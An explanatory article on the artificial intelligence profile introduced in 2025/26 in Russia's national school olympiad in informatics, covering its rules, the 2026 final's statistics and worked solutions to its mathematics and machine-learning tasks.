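# The artificial intelligence profile in Russia's national school olympiad in informatics

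## The national olympiad and the division of informatics into four profiles

The artificial intelligence profile is an informatics contest in the All-Russian Olympiad of Schoolchildren, Russia's state-run system of competitions in school subjects. It was new in the 2025/26 school year. Until then, the olympiad had held a single informatics contest. It now holds four, which the organisers call profiles: programming, artificial intelligence, information security and robotics. Each has its own tasks and rounds. The first final in this form took place in Moscow in March 2026, with between 1,230 and 1,250 students.

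The national olympiad covers 24 subjects and draws more than 6.5 million students a year, according to ITMO.NEWS (2026). ITMO.NEWS is the news service of ITMO University in St Petersburg, which has long hosted the informatics contest. Six of the 24 subjects are foreign languages, and the others range from mathematics and physics to law, physical education and "labour (technology)". Two of the four informatics profiles came from labour (technology), which is a practical school subject.

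### Stages, tasks and advancement

The Russian Ministry of Education set out the olympiad's rules in order No. 678, *Об утверждении Порядка проведения всероссийской олимпиады школьников* (2020) ("On approving the procedure for holding the All-Russian Olympiad of Schoolchildren"), and has amended the order several times. Under the order, the olympiad's two main purposes are to find and develop able students and to select Russia's teams for international olympiads. A student passes through up to four stages in one school year.

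| Stage | Ends by | Grades | Organiser | Who writes the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School | 1 November | 5–11 (from 4 in mathematics and Russian) | Local education authority | Municipal subject committee |
| Municipal | 25 December | 7–11 | Local education authority | Regional subject committee |
| Regional | 1 March | 9–11 | Regional education authority | A body under the Ministry, with the central committee for the subject |
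| Final | 30 June | 9–11 | Ministry of Education | The same body and committee |

Students across the country get the same tasks only from the regional stage on. Before that, local and regional committees write their own, following recommendations that the central committees help to draft. This is routine in long-established subjects, but in a new one dozens of regional committees have to write their first tasks within a few months, and students in different regions may take rather different contests under the same name.

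Students ordinarily qualify for a stage by scoring high enough in the stage below. The municipal organiser sets the passing score for the municipal stage, the regional organiser sets it for the regional stage, and the Ministry sets it for the final, separately for each subject and grade, aiming for roughly equal numbers of finalists from each grade. Students who won an award at a stage the year before may also go straight to that stage if they are still at school. The two awards are winner (*pobeditel*) and prize-winner (*prizyor*).

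A third route applies only to the final. If nobody in a region reaches the passing score in a subject, the region may send one student. The organisers take everyone who scored at least half the passing score, divide each student's points by the passing score for that student's grade, and rank the results in a single list. Suppose the passing score is 300 in grade 11 and 250 in grade 9. An eleventh-grader with 210 points has 70 per cent of the passing score and a ninth-grader with 190 has 76 per cent, so the ninth-grader goes. If that student declines, the place goes to the next student on the list.

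The Ministry's order defines this quota by subject, not by profile. Taken literally, this wording means that a region with one successful programmer has used its quota for informatics and gets no guaranteed place in artificial intelligence, however weak its results there. In practice, the Ministry may apply the rule to each profile separately, as it does with last year's awards. The difference matters considerably to regions with little teaching in artificial intelligence, because only the quota guarantees a region a place in the final regardless of how it compares with the rest of the country.

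Few students reach the final. In 2022/23, when informatics was still one contest, about 639,000 students took part in the school stage, 66,000 in the municipal stage, 6,900 in the regional stage and 349 in the final.

### What an award is worth

Most Russian school-leavers enter university on their marks in the Unified State Exam, the national leaving examination. Winners and prize-winners of the olympiad's final can skip that competition and be admitted without entrance examinations. This right comes from Article 71 of the federal education law, as cited in Derzhavin Tambov State University's *Информация о предоставляемых поступающим особых правах и преимуществах при приеме на обучение*, a notice on special admission rights for 2025.

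The Ministry's order limits how many students can obtain it. Winners and prize-winners together may make up no more than 45 per cent of those invited to the final in a subject, and winners alone no more than 8 per cent. Either award requires at least half of the maximum score. Most of the selection therefore happens before the final, where close to one in two students can receive an award if enough of them meet the score requirement.

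According to ITMO.NEWS, the award gives access to degree programmes that correspond to the subject of the contest. All four informatics profiles belong to the same school subject, and the description does not distinguish between them. By that description, an award in artificial intelligence carries the same right as one in programming or robotics. The description does not specify which programmes correspond to informatics at a particular university, or whether a university might match, say, a robotics award to an engineering degree and an artificial intelligence award to a degree in data analysis. An applicant would have to check the university's admission rules.

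Smaller benefits begin one stage earlier. ITMO, for instance, adds seven points to the applications of students who won an award at the regional stage. Alexey Itin, the executive secretary of ITMO's admissions office, told the news service that the quality of schooling in the region directly affects the level of the university's applicants, so it helps students prepare as well as hosting the rounds.

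### The contest before 2025/26

The old informatics olympiad was a contest in algorithmic programming, and it continues almost unchanged as the programming profile. In *Об изменениях в проведении олимпиады по информатике* ("On changes to the informatics olympiad"), which explained the reform to schools, local organiser Natalia Pasechnik described this profile as the traditional olympiad under a new name.

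A task of this kind describes a problem and specifies the formats of the input and the answer. The student writes a program that reads the data and prints the answer. Suppose the input is a list of 200,000 daily temperatures and the task is to find the warmest run of 100,000 consecutive days. The obvious program adds up 100,000 numbers for every possible starting day, which takes about ten billion additions and exceeds the time limit. A faster program adds up the first run, then finds each subsequent total by subtracting the temperature of the day that drops out and adding that of the day that comes in. This takes a few hundred thousand operations. Both programs are correct, but only the faster one earns full marks.

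The scoring rewards this difference. Vologda Region's rules for the municipal stage, *Требования к организации и проведению муниципального этапа Всероссийской олимпиады школьников по информатике* (2025), set out the usual procedure. An automatic system compiles the program and runs it on a series of tests that the student has not seen, and no juror reads the code or judges its style. The program passes a test if it gives the right answer within the time and memory limits. Points are proportional to the number of tests passed, up to 100 for each task regardless of difficulty. The student learns the score during the round, may submit again, and keeps the best result.

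The olympiad's tasks have to build on the advanced school curriculum. Tsvetkova and Kiryukhin (2025) report in *School Startup in Olympiad in Informatics* that the advanced informatics course under the standard Russia introduced in 2023 complies fully with the syllabus of the International Olympiad in Informatics, the world contest in algorithmic programming for school students. A strong student could therefore use much the same material to prepare for the school course, the national final and the international team.

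Andrey Stankevich chairs the central methodology committee for informatics, an expert body that helps write the regional and final tasks, and is dean of ITMO's Information Technologies and Programming Faculty. In an interview with ITMO.NEWS, he recalled learning programming from books and extra classes until he got his first computer in 1996, in ninth grade. He took a first-class diploma at the national olympiad and entered ITMO in 1998. From 2001 to 2019 he coached the university's team for the International Collegiate Programming Contest, the main world competition for university students, which ITMO first won in 2004. He counts the 2008 victory among his most memorable results because no member of that team had been a winner of the national school olympiad.

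### The order of February 2025

The Ministry of Education made the change by order No. 121 of 18 February 2025, which amended the general rules. Under clause 3.1 of the amended order, from 1 July 2025 the olympiad in informatics runs in the four profiles, while the technology olympiad keeps only two, "home culture, design and technology" and "equipment, technology and technical creativity". The clause includes no explanation, so any motive for the change, such as the rising importance of artificial intelligence or a wish to group all computing contests together, is an inference.

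Information security and robotics were previously profiles of the national olympiad in technology. A transitional rule in the same order admits last year's award-holders in those two profiles to the informatics finals of the same names, and last year's award-holders in informatics to the programming final. The rule does not cover artificial intelligence because that profile had no predecessor in the national olympiad. The Ministry already ran a separate contest, the All-Russian AI Olympiad, which the Ministry of Education (2024) dates to 2021, but its award-holders receive no place in the final under the rule.

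The reform renamed one contest, moved two and created one, the artificial intelligence profile. Because that profile was new, nobody could qualify for its first final with an award from the previous year, as some finalists in the three older profiles could. Everyone had to qualify through that winter's regional stage or, where it applied, the regional quota.

How much the four contests differ in form can be seen from the municipal stage in Vologda.

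| Profile | Origin | Rounds in Vologda, 2025/26 | Maximum score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | The old informatics olympiad | One round at the computer, 3 h 55 min in grades 9–11 | 500 |
| Artificial intelligence | New | One round at the computer, 3 h 55 min in grades 9–11 | 500 |
| Information security | Technology | Theory, 90 min; practical, 180 min | 60 |
| Robotics | Technology | Theory, 120 min; practical, 180 min | 50 |

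The two profiles from technology kept a format with separate theoretical and practical rounds. The artificial intelligence profile took over the format of the programming contest, with five tasks of 100 points each, the same automatic checking and the same trial round beforehand. In the list of software that schools had to install, the only items specific to artificial intelligence are numpy and pandas, two Python libraries for handling numbers and tables. The Vologda rules also end with a reading list of 27 books and 14 online resources. Nearly all of them deal with algorithms and competitive programming, and none is mainly about machine learning.

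Time was also short. The invitational round is an optional online practice contest that schoolchildren can try in spring. On 29–30 May 2025, three months after the order, it still had a single informatics contest, and every task in the senior group was a programming task, according to the Talent and Success foundation's *Informatics* (2025). The foundation runs the Sirius centre for gifted children, whose platform many regions use for the school stage. Artificial intelligence had its own practice contest a year later, on 19–20 May 2026, according to the foundation's *ICT* (2026), so the first cohort had none in the invitational round.

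The regional committees were not much better off. The Ministry held a national meeting for them in Moscow on 22–24 October 2025. The school stage was due to end within days, and the municipal stage, for which the regional committees write the tasks, had to be over by 25 December. The meeting's programme, *Программа Всероссийского совещания «Организация проведения всероссийской олимпиады школьников в 2025/26 учебном году»* (2025), allots two hours of one afternoon to the methodological seminar on informatics. It lists Stankevich and a colleague from the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology under programming. The groups for robotics and information security each include a deputy chair of the central committee. Artificial intelligence has one speaker, Artur Ignatiev, a research engineer at St Petersburg State University who also worked with Stankevich on the tasks for the new contest.

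The February order had meanwhile set stricter requirements for the people who write and mark tasks. Committee members and jurors at the municipal and regional stages now need at least three years' work in the field that matches the olympiad's profile, although former olympiad award-holders are exempt from much of this. The requirement is sensible, but it is much easier to meet in St Petersburg than in a region where few people have both three years' work in machine learning and experience of running school competitions.

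Pasechnik acknowledged the same problem in schools. She wrote that not every school can prepare students for all four profiles, and that the purpose of the olympiad is to find able students who may be studying one of these fields by themselves. A new contest can realistically do this before any teaching supports it. This also meant that in the first year the artificial intelligence profile depended heavily on students with access to a club, a university course or a well-informed parent.

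### One profile or several

Clause 3.1 does not make clear whether a student may enter more than one profile, and organisers gave schools different answers. The question matters to anyone choosing between the old contest and the new one.

Pasechnik told schools that a student could take part in only one informatics profile, even though the four contests fell on different days. She cited a Ministry instruction without giving its number or date, and asked teachers to explain the limit when students signed up for the school stage. But organisers in Moscow Region told students they could enter several profiles at the school stage in October 2025, for example robotics on Monday, artificial intelligence on Wednesday and programming on Thursday. Pasechnik explicitly applied the limit to the school stage, so it is unlikely to have started only at the municipal stage. More likely, the rule reached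 the regions late or they read it differently.

Where the limit applied, it put the new profile at a disadvantage. A tenth-grader with an award from the 2025 informatics final was guaranteed a place in the 2026 programming final. To enter the artificial intelligence profile instead, the student would have had to give up that place, start again from the lower stages and compete in a contest with no past papers from earlier national finals. Students without an award had less to lose, but they too had to choose between a contest with decades of training material and one with almost none. In Moscow Region, they could try both before deciding.

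## The first final with four profiles, spring 2026

The informatics final most probably took place in Moscow on 22–28 March 2026. Some reports date it to April, but ITMO.NEWS announced the March dates after the regional stage. The Ministry of Education had set the time and place of every final in order No. 823 of 19 November 2025.

There is little sign that the Ministry rescheduled the final. A statistical digest of the season by the Golden Section foundation, which runs the olympiad in Sverdlovsk Region, lists the orders that governed the finals, including an amendment to the passing scores but none to the dates. The 24 finals ran from 14 March to 4 May, so more than half of the season fell in April. This may be why April became associated with informatics.

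| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | The Ministry sets the dates and places of the finals (order No. 823) |
| 17 January 2026 | First round of the regional stage in artificial intelligence |
| 16 February | The Ministry sets the passing scores for the finals (order No. 84) |
| 14 March | The season of finals begins |
| 22–28 March | Informatics final in Moscow, on the dates announced by ITMO |
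| 3 April | The Ministry amends the passing scores (order No. 235) |
| 4 May | The season of finals ends |

### Four contests in one week

The January regional stage is the best guide to how the four contests differed, because the same central committee helps write the tasks for both stages. According to ITMO.NEWS, students at ITMO University's regional rounds wrote code, developed a control system for a robot's movements or repelled a cyberattack, depending on the profile.

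Robotics had the most elaborate format. Moscow's procedure for the regional robotics contest (2026) included a written theory round, a practical round and the defence of an engineering project that each student had built to a common technical specification. The organisers banned communication devices in all three. If the final followed the same pattern, its hosts needed space for working robots and a jury to hear project defences, as well as computers for the programmers and the artificial intelligence contestants. ITMO's announcement gives the city but not the venues or the hours of the rounds.

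The January timetable would have made it hard for a student in Moscow to compete in both the robotics and artificial intelligence profiles, even if the rules allowed it. Moscow held its robotics rounds on 17 and 19 January, and the first artificial intelligence round was also on 17 January.

The rules probably became stricter early in the season. The Golden Section digest includes a Ministry letter of 11 September 2025, No. 03-1763, which clarified how students could take part in subjects with several profiles. This is probably the instruction that Pasechnik cited for the limit of one profile per student. The date would explain some of the confusion among organisers, since the school year had already begun and many schools were about to sign students up for the first stage.

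### Qualifying for the final

The Ministry published the passing scores less than five weeks before the informatics final. Order No. 84 of 16 February set the regional-stage score a student needed in each subject, and order No. 235 of 3 April changed some of these scores. The Golden Section foundation cites the amendment without giving the scores or naming the subjects affected.

The amendment almost certainly did not affect who competed in informatics. If the March dates are right, it came six days after that final ended. A lower passing score could still have admitted more students in physics, where the final began two days after the amendment, or in the subjects that followed. If the informatics final instead took place later in April, the amendment could have enlarged it too, so its effect on informatics depends on which dates are correct.

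All contestants in artificial intelligence worked on the same tasks at the regional stage. The first-round paper, *Всероссийская олимпиада школьников по информатике* (2026), was a single set for grades 9 to 11, whereas Moscow's robotics contest had a separate set for each grade. The passing score, however, depends on the grade. Suppose the Ministry required 400 points from eleventh-graders and 330 from ninth-graders. A ninth-grader with 350 points would go to Moscow, but an eleventh-grader with 390 would not, despite scoring higher on the same tasks.

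This arrangement favours younger students, and there is a good case for that in a new contest. Eleventh-graders have had two more years of mathematics and programming than ninth-graders, and might take most of the places if everyone sat the same paper with the same passing score. They also leave school within months, while a ninth-grader who won an award in March 2026 can compete for two more years and has a guaranteed place in the next final.

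Such returning students take up a fair number of places in older contests, but the first final in artificial intelligence had no places of this kind. Sverdlovsk Region, for example, received 151 invitations to the finals in all 24 subjects. According to the digest, 116 came through passing scores, 28 (almost a fifth) through awards at the previous year's final and seven through the regional quota.

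### The number of finalists

Reports of total attendance in informatics range from about 1,230 to 1,250. The higher figure may count students who were invited, and the lower one students who came. Five of the 151 invitations to Sverdlovsk were declined. The same rate in informatics would remove about 40 students from a list of 1,250, more than enough to explain the gap. Double counting is less likely because each student was limited to one profile and the timetable had clashes.

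Across all subjects, 8,386 students took part in the finals and accounted for 9,208 participations, according to the Ministry of Education figures that the Golden Section foundation reproduces. A student who competed in two subjects counts once in the first number and twice in the second. The foundation says one finalist in nine competed in two subjects, but the totals imply closer to one in ten.

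On these figures, informatics made up about 13.5 per cent of all participations, and roughly one finalist in seven competed in it. The other 23 subjects averaged about 350 participations each, and informatics had more than three and a half times that average.

The final was that large mostly because four contests were counted as one subject. An equal split of the 1,240 students would put 310 in each profile, slightly fewer than the average subject had. The old informatics final was similar in size, with 349 students in 2022/23. If the programming profile stayed at about that number, the other three averaged just under 300 each. The reform thus seems to have added three contests of ordinary size while keeping as many places for programmers as before.

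The equal split is only a rough guide, since neither ITMO.NEWS nor the Golden Section foundation gives the number of finalists in each profile. The actual number in artificial intelligence could be well above or below 300. It depended on the passing scores, which the Ministry had to set without results from a previous year in the profile.

### Awards and the Minister's assessment

The larger final greatly increased the number of students who could enter university without exams by winning an informatics award. Under the 45 per cent limit, the 1,250 invited students could receive at most 562 awards, including no more than 100 for winners. Applying the same limit to the 349 finalists of 2022/23 gives a maximum of 157 awards.

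Some of this increase is a transfer from technology, where robotics and information security contestants used to receive their awards. The artificial intelligence awards add to the total. With 310 contestants, the profile could have had up to 139 award-holders, about 24 of them winners.

The number of awards in the artificial intelligence profile, and their distribution by grade and region, are less clear. The Golden Section foundation reports awards for informatics as a single subject, so its figures do not separate artificial intelligence from programming. Its region won 18 awards from 38 entries, which suggests that the juries used most of their allowance.

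In May 2026 the Minister of Education, Sergey Kravtsov, called the new profile one of the most sought-after and relevant in the olympiad, according to www1.ru's *Neural Networks in Textbooks* (2026). He was explaining why the Ministry would add artificial intelligence to the advanced school course in informatics from September.

Attendance at the final is a poor test of this claim. The Ministry determines how many students reach the final when it sets the passing scores, so the number in artificial intelligence could reflect how high the passing score was. Entries at the school stage would be much better evidence, since any student in the eligible grades can sign up. They would be especially informative where students could choose only one profile, because each entry in artificial intelligence would show that a student preferred it to programming, robotics and information security.

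### Where the finalists came from

Moscow accounted for 41 per cent of all participations in the 2026 finals, although only about 9 per cent of Russia's population lives there. Together, Moscow and the surrounding Moscow Region accounted for 53 per cent. The table shows the nine regions in the Ministry of Education's top ten for both participations and awards.

| Region | Participations | Share of all participations | Awards | Awards per 100 participations |
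|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow | 3,788 | 41.1% | 1,972 | 52 |
| Moscow Region | 1,116 | 12.1% | 578 | 52 |
| Tatarstan | 563 | 6.1% | 269 | 48 |
| St Petersburg | 519 | 5.6% | 344 | 66 |
| Bashkortostan | 193 | 2.1% | 78 | 40 |
| Sverdlovsk Region | 141 | 1.5% | 63 | 45 |
| Chelyabinsk Region | 141 | 1.5% | 64 | 45 |
| Novosibirsk Region | 104 | 1.1% | 55 | 53 |
| Krasnodar Territory | 101 | 1.1% | 50 | 50 |

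Mordovia is in the top ten only for attendance, with 103 participations, and Udmurtia only for awards, with 39. Both lists wrongly give their numbers as people. Sverdlovsk's 141 participations came from 134 students, and the 578 "people" with awards from Moscow Region match the 578 diplomas in RuNews24.ru's *Учащиеся Подмосковья завоевали 578 дипломов на заключительном этапе Всероссийской олимпиады школьников* (2026), a report of the regional governor's congratulations. Dividing Moscow's 3,788 by the number of students instead of participations gives a share of 45 per cent, which is too high.

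The ten regions with the most participations account for almost three quarters of the total. The roughly 80 other regions share about 2,440, an average of about 30 each, or little more than one student in each of the 24 subjects. A region where nobody reached the passing score in any subject could still send up to 24 students through the quota. For many regions, then, the quota must be an important way into the final.

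Students from these regions also win fewer awards once they arrive. The 45 per cent limit allows about 4,300 awards across all subjects, assuming that a few hundred invited students did not come. The ten regions with the most awards took 3,512 of them. Even if the juries gave out all of these awards, the remaining regions received fewer than 800 from more than 2,400 participations, or at most one for every three. Moscow received more than one for every two, and St Petersburg, with a team about a seventh the size of Moscow's, received two for every three.

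Part of Moscow's lead comes from students who qualified elsewhere. The Golden Section foundation says Sverdlovsk and other regions with strong preparation have a current problem with finalists transferring to schools in Moscow and Moscow Region between the regional stage and the final. Five of Sverdlovsk's 151 invitations in 2026 went to students who then competed for another region.

Five is a noticeable loss for a team of that size, but such late transfers explain little nationally. If every region outside Moscow and Moscow Region had lost students at Sverdlovsk's rate, the total would be about 150 participations, less than 2 per cent of the season. Earlier moves could matter more. A student who moves to a Moscow school in ninth grade and reaches the final in eleventh is counted as a Moscow student. Many of Sverdlovsk's award-holders from the 2025 regional stage did not appear at the next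 one, and a move to another region was among the reasons the foundation heard most often.

The Ministry's regional figures combine all 24 subjects, and the figures for informatics alone may differ. Sverdlovsk's 38 informatics finalists made up about 3 per cent of that final, twice the region's share of participations across all subjects. A region with one or two strong specialist schools can evidently do much better in informatics than in the olympiad as a whole.

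## What the AI profile asks students to do

The regional stage in artificial intelligence had two rounds. In the first, on 17 January 2026, students mostly solved mathematical problems and typed in the answers. In the second, they cleaned up data files and trained models on them. Most tasks at the school and municipal stages resemble those of the first round.

### The first regional round

The first-round paper has eight tasks, each worth 50 points, for a total of 400.

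| Task | What the student has to find | Main skill |
|---|---|---|
| A. Natural numbers | The missing first number of a sequence | Algebra |
| B. Matrices and forgotten activations | The output of a faulty neural network | Linear algebra |
| C. Mean and median | The largest possible gap between the mean and median of ten points | Inequalities |
| D. MAE | The smallest average error of a straight line fitted to 14 observations | Model fitting |
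| E. The turning line | The largest share of a two-coloured rectangle that a line through its centre can classify correctly | Geometry |
| F. NLP | The expected wait for a pair of letters in random text | Probability |
| G. Segments | The possible numbers of ways to choose server jobs that do not overlap | Combinatorics |
| H. The lonely circle | A circle that separates two classes of points | Classification and programming |

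For tasks A to G, students enter one or more numbers. They have ten attempts at each task and see no result until the round is over. Only the last answer counts, and it has to match the correct answer exactly, except in task E, where two correct values out of three earn 25 points. For task H, they submit a program. They have 100 attempts, see their results during the round and earn one point for each of the 50 tests the program passes.

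The Vologda rules for the municipal stage limit attempts at short-answer tasks explicitly to stop students from finding the answer by trial and error. Hiding the results has the same effect. It also makes changing an answer riskier in the regional round, where a student who replaces a correct answer with a wrong one loses the points. The municipal contests in Vologda and Sverdlovsk Region counted the best attempt instead.

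Task A is unrelated to artificial intelligence. Someone writes 100 natural numbers in a row. The second is 1, and each number from the third on is the sum of all the numbers before it. The first number is then erased, and one of the remaining numbers is 123456123456123456. Students have to find every possible value of the erased number.

If the erased number is x, the third number is x + 1, the fourth is (x + 1) + (x + 1) = 2(x + 1), and the fifth is 4(x + 1). Each number after the third is twice the previous one, because it is the sum of the previous number and all the numbers before that, which add up to the previous number. From the third on, the numbers are therefore x + 1 multiplied by 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.

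The large number must then be x + 1 multiplied by a power of two. It can be halved exactly six times, because 123456 is 64 × 1929, and the result is the odd number 1929001929001929. So x + 1 is the large number divided by 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64, and subtracting 1 gives seven answers:

- 1929001929001928
- 3858003858003857
- 7716007716007715
- 15432015432015431
- 30864030864030863
- 61728061728061727
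- 123456123456123455

A student who finds six of the seven gets no points. The choice of tool also matters, because Excel keeps only 15 significant digits and would get the last digits of these numbers wrong, while Python handles whole numbers of any length.

Task B concerns neural networks, but students can solve it with linear algebra alone. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of weights, then normally adds constants and applies a non-linear function called an activation. In the task's story, a student forgot the constants and the activations. His network takes the two coordinates of a point and produces the red, green and blue values of a pixel, with intermediate layers of 256, 128 and 64 numbers.

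Without activations, a chain of matrix multiplications has the same effect as a single matrix, so the sizes of the intermediate layers do not matter. The paper gives the colours at two points: (60, 40, 100) at (−2, 3) and (200, 50, 80) at (1, 3). Students must find the colour at (−7, 6), which equals three times the first point minus the second. Combining the colours the same way gives (180 − 200, 120 − 50, 300 − 80) = (−20, 70, 220). The last step of the program replaces negative values with 0 and values above 255 with 255, so the answer is (0, 70, 220). This is a good task because it shows why real networks need activations and gives students everything they need to solve it.

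Task F is titled "NLP", short for natural language processing. A program starts with the letters DS and adds one letter at a time, choosing each at random from a short list that depends only on the letter before it. This is the simplest kind of language model. Students must find how many letters the program will add, on average, before ML appears.

Students can solve this by writing an equation for the expected wait from each letter. After M, for example, the program adds L half the time, which ends the wait, and N the other half. The wait from M is therefore one step plus half the wait from N. Some letters follow the same rules, so the nine letters give six different equations. Solving them gives an expected wait of 14.42 letters for a text ending in S. Anyone who has studied random processes would recognise the method, even if they knew nothing about language processing.

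Task G describes training jobs of equal length on a shared server that never runs more than two at once. Jobs that overlap form chains. A chain of one, two, three or four jobs allows 2, 3, 5 or 8 choices of jobs that do not overlap, including the choice of none, and these counts are Fibonacci numbers. To combine separate chains, a student multiplies their counts, then subtracts 1 because the choice must include at least one job. Exactly 44 totals between 1500 and 2025 are possible, from 1507 to 2024, and the student must enter all of them. A short program helps a great deal, although the jury sees only the numbers.

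Task C is pure mathematics. Ten points lie between 0 and 1, at least 0.01 apart, and every interval of length 0.25 must contain at least one. The mean and median differ most when six points are spaced 0.01 apart from 0 to 0.05 and the other four are as close to 1 as the rules allow, at 0.30, 0.55, 0.80 and 1. The mean is then 0.28, the median 0.045 and the difference 0.235.

Tasks D and H are closest to machine learning. In task D, students fit a straight line to 14 points to minimise the mean absolute error (MAE), the average vertical distance between the line and the points. At least one best line passes through two or more of the points, so students can compare the 91 lines through pairs of points and choose the one with the smallest error.

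Task H comes with a working Python example that uses pandas and scikit-learn, a standard machine-learning library. The example reads points of two classes and trains a support vector machine, a method that finds the straight line separating the classes with the widest margin. The student, however, has to find a circle with one class inside it and the other outside.

A linear method can still separate the points in the example if the student gives each one a third coordinate, x² + y². Every circle in the original picture then corresponds to a plane in three dimensions, which the method can find. In the sample data, x² + y² is at most 4 for the five inner points and at least 16 for the five outer points. A cut at 9 separates them, which gives a circle of radius 3 around the origin.

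Adding a feature so that a simple model can solve a harder problem is a basic machine learning technique, and a student who has seen it has an advantage. A good programmer could also find the circle by geometry. With either approach, a correct idea may still fail some of the 50 tests, because the task allows up to 100,000 points with coordinates up to a billion, and the squares become so large that ordinary floating-point arithmetic loses digits.

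### Training a model in the second round

The second round had four tasks, and their solutions are in *Разбор второго тура Регионального этапа ВсОШ по ИИ 2025/2026* ("Solutions to the second round of the regional stage in AI"). The third task, on the cost of renting flats in Moscow and the surrounding region, is a standard machine-learning exercise.

Students receive a training file that describes 5,775 flats with their prices and a test file that describes 5,776 other flats without prices. The student's program learns from the training file how price depends on area, floor, nearest metro station and other features. It then predicts prices for the flats in the test file, and the jury compares these predictions with the real prices, which only the jury has. If students could see the test prices, a program could memorise them and score perfectly without being able to price a new flat.

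Most of the published solution is data cleaning, because the files are full of errors:

1. **Names.** The training file has 1,606 different entries for metro stations, many of them variants such as "Metro X", "X station" and "Moscow: X". Removing the extra words leaves 275. The test file has 19 labels for the type of flat, including English ones, and 12 of these never occur in the training file. The solution reduces them all to "new" and "old".
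2. **Missing values.** Each of the four area columns lacks more than a quarter of its values. A separate text column repeats the areas, so the solution fills some of the gaps from there and the rest with the median.
3. **Units.** Some walking times to the metro are impossibly long or short, probably because someone confused hours with minutes. The solution divides times of 60 or more by 60 and multiplies those below 1 by 60.
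4. **Duplicates.** The solution deletes repeated rows from the training file.

The solution then trains a model using CatBoost, a free library from the Russian technology company Yandex. CatBoost builds a series of small decision trees, 3,000 in this solution. Each tree is a set of yes-or-no questions about the flat, and each new tree corrects part of the error left by the earlier ones.

The measure of error, or metric, is the root mean square error (RMSE). To calculate it, one squares the error for each flat, averages the squares and takes the square root. If three predictions are wrong by 3, 4 and 12, the squares add up to 169, their average is 56.3 and the RMSE is 7.5. The mean absolute error of the same predictions is 6.3. RMSE is higher because squaring gives extra weight to the largest error.

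On the training data, the model's error fell from 38.4 after the first tree to 8.0 after the last. On the test data it was 13.9, in the file's price units, which are probably thousands of roubles a month. A model usually does better on examples it has already seen, and some of what it learned from them does not apply to other flats, so the jury can judge how well a student has done only from the test error.

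The jury then has to turn the error into points. The solution for the flats stops at the error, but contests of this kind often choose one error that scores zero and another that scores full marks, with a sliding scale between them. Suppose an error of 38 scored 0 points, because a program could get about that by giving every flat the average price, and an error of 14 scored 100. An error of 20 would then score 75, since it is three quarters of the way from 38 to 14. On such a scale, a student who cleans half the data still gets some points, unlike in most of the first round.

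The other three tasks call for related skills. In the first, students study a catalogue of 500 products and a list of which ones customers viewed together. They count the phones with high ratings, find the laptop brand with the highest average price, and finally count the groups of linked products that contain both a phone and an accessory, of which there are 11. The task involves data handling and a standard graph problem, but no model.

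The second task is clustering, which means sorting data into groups without any labelled examples. In their solution, the setters plot the columns against each other and find that only the second and seventh are useful. They then apply k-means, which places a chosen number of centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its points and repeats. With four centres, this scores 0.9435. The plot shows one group spilling over into a shape like the letter C, so the setters move the boundary by hand, which raises the score to 0.9814.

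In the fourth, "The Martian Archivist", students sort records into 25 classes. There are 50,000 training records with 16 numerical features each, but only 4,298 have a single label. The other 45,702 are ambiguous, mostly because they have several possible labels. The published solution first averages the single-label records in each class to find the class's centre, so that it can assign a new record to the class with the nearest centre. The natural next step is to use these centres to choose among the possible labels of the ambiguous records. School exercises seldom include imperfect labels, which are common in practical work.

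### Computers and software

None of this needs powerful equipment. CatBoost built its 3,000 trees in about five seconds, and the published solutions train no neural networks, which often need special processors.

The municipal requirements were modest too. Sverdlovsk's equipment list specifies a dual-core processor of at least 1.5 GHz, 4 GB of memory and 1 GB of free disk space. Schools had to install tools for C++, C#, Pascal, Java and Python, and the LibreOffice office suite, and block every website except the contest system and the region's olympiad site. Vologda also required spreadsheet software, and allowed access to programming manuals and to two local sites that held the data file for one of the artificial intelligence tasks.

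Software may be a greater obstacle than hardware. The Sverdlovsk list does not mention any Python data libraries, while the Vologda list includes numpy and pandas. Anyone following the solutions to the second regional round would also need scikit-learn and CatBoost. A student who had practised only with the municipal software would therefore meet new tools at the regional stage, and learning them during the contest would take a lot of time.

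### School and municipal papers

Moscow's school-stage paper for grades 9 to 11, *Разбор заданий школьного этапа ВсОШ 2025/26 по искусственному интеллекту 9-11 классы* ("Solutions to the school-stage tasks in artificial intelligence"), has eight tasks worth 112 points. Its best task on artificial intelligence concerns a nature reserve that wants to recognise rare pink lemurs automatically. The test group has 100 animals, ten of them pink. Model A labels every lemur ordinary and model B labels every lemur pink, while C and D make genuine attempts. Students have to find the best model on each of five measures, including these four:

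| Model | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (none pink) | 0.90 | 0 | Undefined | 0.50 |
| B (all pink) | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.81 |
| D | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.82 |

Accuracy is the share of all lemurs that the model labels correctly. Recall is the share of pink lemurs it finds, and precision is the share of its "pink" labels that are right. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of ordinary lemurs labelled correctly. Model A has the highest accuracy but never finds a pink lemur, so it is useless to the reserve. The paper defines every measure, so students need no prior knowledge of them, and they learn as they work that accuracy alone can be a misleading way to judge a model.

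Several other tasks in the paper use machine learning terms for ordinary school mathematics. In one, students minimise a "loss function" of two variables by completing the square. In another, a "cluster" is a set of whole numbers whose differences are all divisible by k. The solutions would be the same without these terms.

The municipal paper for the same grades in Moscow, *Разбор заданий муниципального этапа ВсОШ 2025/26 по искусственному интеллекту 9-11 классы* ("Solutions to the municipal-stage tasks in artificial intelligence"), has six tasks of 100 points. In the first, a chatbot misreads a photographed power aᵇ as the product a × b, and its answer is 110 too small. The only solution is 5³ − 5 × 3 = 110, so the chatbot answered 15. The last is a demanding algorithmic problem about cutting the smallest rectangle that contains every colour out of a heat map. Either task could appear in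 another olympiad with a different story.

The third task in this paper is closer to the profile's subject. A model always predicts the same number c, and the true values are 1, 2, 3, 9, 10 and 10. Students find the best c under two measures of error, which lead to different answers. For the sum of absolute errors, any number from 3 to 9 is equally good, and students must give the smallest, 3. For the sum of squared errors, the best choice is the mean, 35/6 (about 5.8).

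*Муниципальный этап ВсОШ в Свердловской области 2025-2026 учебный год по предмету Информатика* ("Municipal stage in Sverdlovsk Region, informatics") contains a mistake in its sixth task. Five programs, called loggers, record a server's response time. Students have to find which logger most often departs from the median of its row, but the rule in brackets counts a value as abnormal if it differs from the mean by more than 50 milliseconds.

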